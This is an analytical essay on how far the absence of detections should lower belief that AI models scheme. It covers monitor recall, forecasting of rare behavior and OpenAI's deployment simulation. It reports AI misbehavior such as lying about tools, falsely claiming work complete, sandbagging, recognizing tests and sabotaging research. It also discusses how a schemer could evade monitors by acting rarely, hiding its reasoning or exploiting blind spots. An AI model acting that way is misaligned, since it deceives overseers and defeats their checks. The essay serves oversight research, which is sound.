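If the monitor's true recall for scheming were 77%, and reviewers recognized everything it flagged, OpenAI's clean record from March would be consistent with at most two undetected acts. But Griffin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real miss rate can't be inferred directly from its miss rate on synthetic examples. The real rate could be higher or lower.

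Synthetic tests can make a monitor look better than it is. A transcript may contain traces of the instructions testers gave the agent, such as a phrase no real user or agent would write, and the monitor may flag that phrase instead of the misbehavior. Anthropic raises a related problem with its own secret-keeping tests. Because the secret goal appears in the agent's instructions, the agent may be more likely to let it slip than a model that acquired a hidden goal in training.

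Tests can also make a monitor look worse than it would in real use. Testers may know how the monitor works and can discard their failed attempts, while a deployed model might not have that knowledge or a chance to practice. In Griffin and colleagues' tests, the monitor also excused some harmful acts because the transcripts made them look like honest misunderstandings. This was a side effect of how the testers created the transcripts, and it may rarely happen in real use.

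Companies often deal with this uncertainty by making their tests deliberately harsh, reasoning that a monitor that catches unusually difficult attacks should also catch ordinary ones. Griffin and colleagues point out that if the attacks are very harsh, the monitor will probably miss many of them, and the company can dismiss the result as unrealistic. If the attacks are milder, the company can't be confident that real ones won't be harder. They conclude that a company needs to explain why its synthetic cases are informative about deployment, and they consider doing so convincingly an unsolved problem.

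As a partial check, a company can run its monitor on real incidents, as Anthropic did with the seven internal transcripts and the Mythos 5 case, and compare the results with those from its synthetic tests. In the Mythos 5 case, the comparison exposed a weakness that, as far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published evaluation had caught. But a company can test only the incidents that somebody found, and those are probably easier to detect than the rest.

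## Estimating rates too low to observe

When 1,000 queries produce no misbehavior, the rule of three gives every query equal weight, even though one may have had a one in 10,000 chance of producing misbehavior and another a one in a trillion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed how to measure these differences and use them to forecast what will happen over many more queries.

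### A probability for every query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query in different ways. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a particular behavior. If about 3 in 1,000 replies to a query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%, and a tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal.

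Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, but that takes a great many tries when the probability is tiny. They can calculate the chance of a specific sentence without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This calculation leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words.

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability usually rises with the number of queries, so testers need to know how quickly it rises in order to forecast the risk.

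### Extending the curve

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Under the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of this fraction falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

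ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The testers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample. To forecast the maximum among n queries, they find the score that only one query in n exceeds, by setting S to 1/n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

They then convert that score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. A line through just those two points has a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5, and gives these forecasts:

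| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

If all the queries follow this curve, the average chance of a bad reply is about one in a million. A test with one reply per query would find nothing about 99.9% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, roughly 3,000 times the average. The forecast is much more precise because it uses a measure of how close each query came to producing the behavior.

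That precision depends on the line continuing beyond the data, which the rule of three doesn't require. The forecast also depends on very few queries. If the highest probability in the sample had been one in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about one in 3,000 instead of one in 60. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any single query, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

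### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a Claude model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, so the longest forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the sample.

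The extreme-value forecasts for specific harmful sentences were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

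The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release a model. The extreme-value method underestimated the maximum only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 replies would contain the harmful sentence. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

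In a smaller and more realistic test, they collected 100 to 500 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. The average error in the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This test was easier in one respect, because a few hundred replies per query can reveal only fairly large probabilities.

The experiment closest to scheming used two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's own weights or other important information outside the company. The researchers wrote 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had raised the probability of a misaligned answer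 above 50%.

Jones and colleagues warn that answers to such questions might not match behavior on more open-ended tasks. A scheming model would also have a reason to choose the harmless answer.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sought to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation, without limiting the behavior to one fixed sentence. They first showed that sampling a single reply to each query can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

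Their method, importance sampling, deliberately makes an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that harmful replies are more common, then corrects for the adjustment. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, so the original's elicitation probability is (100/1,000)/500, or one in 5,000. Observing one harmful reply from the original would take about 5,000 attempts on average.

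In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It worked for harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion probability of answering harmfully. The probability rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when the question asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender. A company that measures this probability precisely for one wording may therefore learn little about how the model answers its users.

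Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst case among unseen queries. This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. The queries were rewordings of 309 original questions, with 25 versions of each, split at random between the sample and the unseen set, so nearly every unseen query was probably a paraphrase of something in the sample.

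Importance sampling would be harder to use for estimating rates of scheming. The unsafe version has to misbehave in the same ways the original would, and nobody knows what those ways are. If it sabotages code crudely while the original would do so subtly, even a large sample may contain no subtle cases, and the estimate will be too low. The method also relies on an AI judge to recognize harmful replies, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade the judge.

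### Conditions missing from the sample

Both extreme-value forecasts assume that the sample and the deployment contain the same mix of queries. They fail when a behavior depends on a condition that the sample lacks.

Suppose a model deliberately sabotages its task only when it finds that it can edit its own monitoring software, which happens once in 10 million tasks. A sample of 1,000 tasks has a 0.01% chance of including that situation. The other tasks may still have small elicitation probabilities for sabotage, perhaps because the model sometimes misunderstands instructions, and their scores may form a perfectly straight line. Extending that line would forecast sabotage from misunderstandings at a larger scale, but not what the model does when it can edit its monitor.

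Jones and colleagues did not study such changes in conditions. They suggest drawing the sample from earlier real use or a small trial release and updating forecasts during deployment. Monitors could then track the highest elicitation probability as an early warning before any reply shows the behavior.

### Replaying real conversations before release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

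OpenAI draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and an unreleased model writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real replies and compares the rates.

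The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, developers who use the API, OpenAI employees, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The table shows five of them, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
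|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but that rate tripled too, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to be fixable.

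OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, which is impressive for misbehavior that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was closer for 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when a company most needs a forecast.

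The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March, before the release, and revised them in April, after the release, because they had improved the simulation. They had not yet looked at the real results when they made the revisions.

Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

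### Whether models recognized the test

A scheming model might behave well whenever it suspects a test, so clean results from obvious tests are weak evidence. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests.

The difference also appeared in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In a set of tests for scheming, it did so 62% of the time.

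This is a major advantage over tests that a model can easily identify. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

Agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and other systems. Another AI model therefore makes up the result of each command, using a copy of the original code and records of past commands. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated continuations, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 42% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, so realism has to be checked again for each model.

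### Sandbagging, long-term scheming and other rare behavior

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a higher threshold. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after release, found no new kind, and concluded that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000. The rule of three would give 0.4 in 100,000. Their figure is higher because they assumed that the audit might miss anything appearing fewer than ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. They also assumed that the audit would certainly notice anything appearing ten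 times or more. That assumption may be reasonable for calculator hacking, the only new kind found in the period they studied, but much less so for behavior a model is trying to hide.

OpenAI states no separate limits for sandbagging or long-term scheming, but its general limits apply to both. Detecting deceptive or strategic behavior often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without revealing its intent would just look less capable. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI as writing that if GPT-6 Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

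The simulation also generates only one new reply per conversation. OpenAI found that simulating more replies did not meaningfully improve its estimates, but those estimates concerned faults visible in a single reply. A plan that unfolds over weeks might never be visible in a single reply.

OpenAI now uses the simulation routinely. For its GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, it replayed internal coding work and forecast that Sol would more often take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of Sol's internal use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI had still seen no real case at the highest severity level.

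The break-in at Hugging Face began two days later, and some of the agents involved ran on Sol. A forecast based on ordinary coding work could be accurate for that work and still fail to predict what agents would do in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the card, because it had since changed its simulation. If it kept the old version running alongside the new one, it could check each forecast.

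Williams and colleagues suggest combining simulation with methods like those of Jones and Angell to estimate the rates of rarer failures. A company could generate many replies to each real conversation, measure the elicitation probabilities and extend the curve. But the grader would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, a conversation that could never produce scheming would appear to produce it 0.1% of the time, ten times the true rate for a conversation that produced it once in 10,000 replies. With 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 conversations, staff would have to rule out about 10,000 false flags before fitting the curve.

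## How far zero detections should lower belief in scheming

A long record with no detections should lower the suspicion that a model is scheming. How much depends on how many times a scheming model would have acted by now and on the chance that each act would have led to a confirmed report. The same record can therefore barely lower the suspicion or nearly eliminate it.

### The calculation

Let λ be the average number of acts a scheming model would commit over the period, and d the probability of detecting each act. Monitoring would then produce λ × d confirmed reports on average. If the acts are independent, the chance of no reports is about e^(−λd).

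A model that isn't scheming produces a clean record almost every time, as long as people check each flag before counting it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives a simple result:

new odds of scheming = old odds × e^(−λd)

A reader might think at first that there is a 10% chance that the model schemes (odds of 1 to 9), and that a schemer would have acted about 100 times.

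| Detection probability per act | Reports expected from a schemer | Chance that a schemer has a clean record | Belief in scheming after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 4% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

In the second row, a reader who started at 50% would end at 27% rather than 4%. But both readers would multiply their odds by the same 0.37, so a company can usefully publish that multiplier without deciding what probability readers should start with.

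To calculate how far zero detections should lower belief in scheming, the company has to estimate how often a schemer would act. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, criticizes Anthropic for not giving even a rough idea of what frequency or kind of misbehavior would be compatible with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how surprising a clean record would be if the model were scheming, or how many minor faults it would take to count against the model.

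METR still gave the clean record some weight. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against conspicuous harm, which users would probably notice and report, but much weaker evidence against hidden harm. When METR wrote its review, nobody had yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model during an evaluation.

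### Frequent, rare and opportunistic scheming

A single value of λ obscures large differences between the ways a model might scheme. The model might scheme often and without any particular trigger, scheme without a trigger but very rarely, or behave well until it gets a valuable opportunity, such as a chance to alter its successor's training data when nobody is likely to check.

The next table divides the reader's 10% among these possibilities. A frequent schemer acts once in 100,000 trajectories and a rare one once in 10 million. An opportunistic schemer has a one in ten chance of having met an opportunity and acted on it. The detection probability is 50% throughout. The last column adds another 180 million trajectories of ordinary work that contain no new opportunities.

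| Kind of scheming | Belief before | Acts expected in 20 million trajectories | Belief after 20 million clean trajectories | Belief after 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3% | 200 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Rare | 3% | 2 | 1.2% | Almost zero |
| Opportunistic | 4% | 0.1 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Total | 10% | | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Finding no scheming in the first 20 million trajectories nearly rules out frequent scheming, and finding none in the next 180 million nearly rules out rare scheming. Neither result is evidence against opportunistic scheming, and belief in it rises slightly because two of the alternatives have become very unlikely.

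The number of trajectories is a poor measure of the number of trials here, because an opportunistic schemer is tested only when an opportunity arises. Suppose the company instead found 30 occasions on which its model could have corrupted its successor's training data, and examined each closely enough to have a 50% chance of catching an attempt. A schemer that took half of these opportunities would have a 25% chance of being caught on each occasion and only about a 0.02% chance of getting through all 30 undetected. If the company caught no attempts, the 4% would fall below 0.001%, a larger drop than any amount of routine coding could justify.

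Companies can stage opportunities to misbehave in tests, but these work only if the model believes they are real. METR expects that models can recognize Anthropic's staged scenarios as artificial. If a scheming model recognizes all 30, none of them counts as a real trial.

Staged tests also show that a model with zero detected sabotage in one situation can have a measurable rate in another. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research by any model it tested. But when it had models continue work in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. These results don't show that Mythos Preview has a hidden goal, since it may have been imitating the earlier work.

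Real internal use avoids the problem of staged opportunities, so Anthropic relies on it heavily. Anthropic believes that its staff's everyday use of Mythos Preview probably includes opportunities relevant to every kind of sabotage it worries about. Some evidence supports treating real use as a serious test. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank IST, points out that the most concerning behaviors appeared only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review meant to precede wider deployment. This shows that real use can expose faults that tests miss. But those behaviors were mostly reckless and open, so they don't show that real use would expose a model waiting for the right moment.

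Anthropic acknowledges that real use may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests. It thinks the main remaining risk comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new agent scaffold that triggers behavior nobody has seen before. Zero detections before such a change would be little evidence of how the model behaves after it.

### The blind-spot limit

So far the calculation has assumed that the monitor has some chance of catching every act. Now let b be the probability that, if the model is scheming, the monitor cannot recognize that kind of scheming at all. A schemer then has two ways to keep a clean record. Either the monitor is blind to what it does, or the monitor can see it and misses every act by chance:

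chance of a clean record = b + (1 − b) × e^(−λd)

The second term shrinks toward zero as traffic grows, but the first stays the same, so clean traffic can never lower the odds of scheming to less than b times their starting value. If b is 20%, a 10% belief in scheming (odds of 1 to 9) cannot fall below about 2.2% (odds of 1 to 45).

If the monitor has a 1% chance of detecting each act when it isn't blind, a clean record leaves the probability of scheming at 5.2% if a schemer would have acted 100 times, and at 2.2% if it would have acted 1,000 times. The probability is still 2.2% at 10,000 acts, because the monitor may be blind. Without the blind spot, it would have been 0.0005% at 1,000 acts.

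Beyond that point, a company can lower its belief further only by reducing b. Lowering b from 20% to 5% would reduce the remaining belief to about 0.6%, and lowering it to 1% would reduce the belief to about 0.1%. One way to reduce b is to run a different kind of monitor over the old logs. If the new monitor would recognize three-quarters of the kinds of scheming that the first one can't, and it finds nothing, b falls from 20% to 5% without any new trajectories.

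Zvi Mowshowitz suggests giving every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks, so that no kind of traffic is completely safe for a schemer. This would cover traffic the monitor otherwise skips, but it would not help if the monitor reads a transcript that contains scheming and fails to flag it. He also suggests adding a category to Anthropic's monitoring for anything the monitor cannot interpret. This could catch kinds of scheming that nobody thought to list, though it would probably also cause many more false alarms.

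The value of b isn't fixed, and bad news can raise it after the fact. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic kept its misalignment rating at the higher level of "low", citing increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. None of those incidents was a confirmed case of scheming, so they did not directly show that the models had hidden goals. They did show that serious behavior could stay in the records for months. If a reader had put b at 5% before the disclosures and 20% after them, the belief left by the same clean record would have risen roughly fourfold, from 0.6% to 2.2%. (Anthropic has published no such numbers.)

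### A model that tries to stay unseen

A model trying to avoid detection would lower d, perhaps far below the value measured on careless misbehavior. It would avoid conspicuous actions, leave less evidence in its reasoning and choose work that people rarely check.

Readers who aren't sure how well a schemer could hide should calculate the chance of a clean record for each possible value of d, the chance of detecting a given act, and then average those chances. Suppose they think d is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%, and expect a schemer to have acted 100 times. A schemer would have almost no chance of a clean record if d is 50%, but a 90% chance if d is 0.1%. The average is about 45%, so a clean record lowers a 10% belief in scheming only to 4.8%. Averaging the values of d first would give about 25%, which would wrongly reduce the belief to nearly zero. Most of the remaining belief is in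 a schemer that hides well, because one that hides badly would almost certainly have been caught.

A careful schemer might also lower λ by acting less. In its April update, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide it cannot risk being caught, and then either never act or act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months. In that case, Anthropic says, a lack of concerning behavior would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. If the model never acts, λ is zero and the reader's belief stays at exactly 10%. The model does no harm in the meantime, but the record gives no assurance about what it will do when its circumstances change.

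### Anthropic's case that a schemer would have been caught

Anthropic's argument is strongest against what it calls coherent misalignment, in which a single misaligned agent is behind most of what the model does, even when the model's behavior looks normal. Such a model would have to keep considering whether to misbehave, and its reasoning might reveal this each time. Monitors would therefore have many more chances to detect the misalignment than there are acts of misbehavior.

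If a schemer considered its hidden goal in one trajectory in 1,000, it would do so 20,000 times in 20 million trajectories. Even if each occasion had only a 0.1% chance of leading to a confirmed report, Anthropic could expect about 20 reports, and the chance of getting none would be about 2 in a billion.

This works only if the model can't reliably keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic tested several of the necessary skills:

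- In one test, staff gave models a secret password and told them never to reveal it. No recent model could keep it reliably through long conversations with an AI investigator.
- In SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed the secret harmful task undetected about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models had managed about 0%.
- When told to attempt a secret task only if it was confident of success, Mythos Preview tried just one SHADE-Arena task and stayed undetected in about 35% of its attempts. On Minimal-LinuxBench, the same instruction made its attempts less successful.
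- Anthropic also asked models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. In the more realistic versions of this test, the models stopped taking the action altogether.

The last two results are relevant to opportunistic scheming because a model that misbehaves only at the right moment has to recognize that moment and hold back the rest of the time. Mythos Preview did not show that it could do this reliably.

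Anthropic adds that a complicated plan involving many copies of a model would have to spread through code, internal messages and other text that monitors or employees can read. If the plan reached hundreds of copies within a few days, somebody would probably come across it. This is a good argument against a large conspiracy, but it doesn't apply to a copy acting alone.

Clean records from earlier models also lower the starting belief that the next model is scheming. Anthropic believes that if any earlier model had been coherently pursuing dangerous goals, there would have been warning signs, because those models had limited ability to hide. None appeared, so its training methods probably tend to produce models without such goals. Anthropic gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous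 releases. The argument also depends on the earlier records being accurate, so if they missed some misbehavior, the new starting belief may be too low.

Anthropic considers three explanations for having found no dangerous hidden tendencies in Mythos Preview. The model may not have any, it may have concealed them, or the assessment may not have brought them out. Concealment corresponds to a low d, and a failure to bring them out corresponds to a low λ. Anthropic is moderately confident that the absence of such tendencies is significantly more likely than either alternative.

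The evidence on concealment is the weakest. Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview could have deliberately done badly on these tests, although it thinks this unlikely. METR had raised a similar problem with the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed with three of the report's four main claims but marked itself "Uncertain" on the other, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. One reason was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide things, so its tests might have understated what the model could do.

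### The critics' reply

Mowshowitz agrees with more of this than his tone suggests. He thinks the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now, and that if severe misalignment were pervasive, "we would probably know". He disagrees mainly about misalignment that is less severe or less widespread.

First, he doubts that Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly, because the company found its own models' break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a search.

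This objection is strong against the claim that Anthropic would notice problems anywhere. It is weaker against the repeated-chances argument, which concerns traffic that monitors read, because nobody had read most of the break-in transcripts. Offline monitors later failed to recognize the Mythos 5 break-in, which weakens that argument more because the model does not seem to have been trying to hide it.

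Mowshowitz also distinguishes random misses from systematic ones. He thinks losing real cases at random between the monitor and the reviewers would be worrying but probably fine, because enough would still get through. If the losses follow a pattern, or if a model can cause them, he thinks there is "a real problem". The 20,000 chances in Anthropic's favor could then amount to only one, because they would all have the same result.

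He also does not accept that misalignment is much less dangerous when it appears only in certain contexts, such as when the model is confident it is not being tested or has a lot to gain. Anthropic partly agrees. It says that its assessment provides less evidence about narrow, context-dependent misalignment, and that it relies more on real use and monitoring in those cases.

Mowshowitz's final objection is that capable agents wait. People who have only one chance at something, and would lose a great deal by failing, often do nothing until they are about to lose the chance or are very sure of success. A model that understood the consequences of being caught might likewise hold back long after it became able to scheme. Anthropic expects a schemer's earlier, clumsier attempts to give warning, whereas Mowshowitz expects few attempts before a tipping point.

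Nobody has observed a model waiting in this way, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview would have done it badly. But OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this evidence becomes less useful as models become more capable.

### Where the two sides part

The dispute is about how often a schemer would act and whether the monitors' misses are independent. The table shows a 10% belief in scheming after a clean record, assuming the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting an act it can recognize.

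| Acts expected from a schemer | Independent misses | 20% chance of a complete blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost zero | 2.2% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 7.1% |

If a schemer would act often, nearly all the doubt left after zero detections is about whether the monitor has blind spots. But if it would act only once, zero detections should lower belief in scheming very little, even if the monitor has no blind spot. A reader who shares Mowshowitz's view of patient schemers could therefore accept every recall figure Anthropic publishes and remain almost as worried as before.

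Anthropic expects the most common risks to involve repeated attempts, but it makes an exception for acute attacks in which the first attempt changes the model's weights or prompts in a way that discourages later ones. Its argument also covers only reversible harm, so it is least useful against a single successful act that does permanent damage.

Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from an unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If such a misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, monitoring has already failed to detect it many times. Estimates of what would happen next should therefore assume a low detection probability d, because a high d would have exposed the problem. A value of d that seemed reasonable before deployment is too optimistic for this scenario, which is the one the company needs the estimate for.
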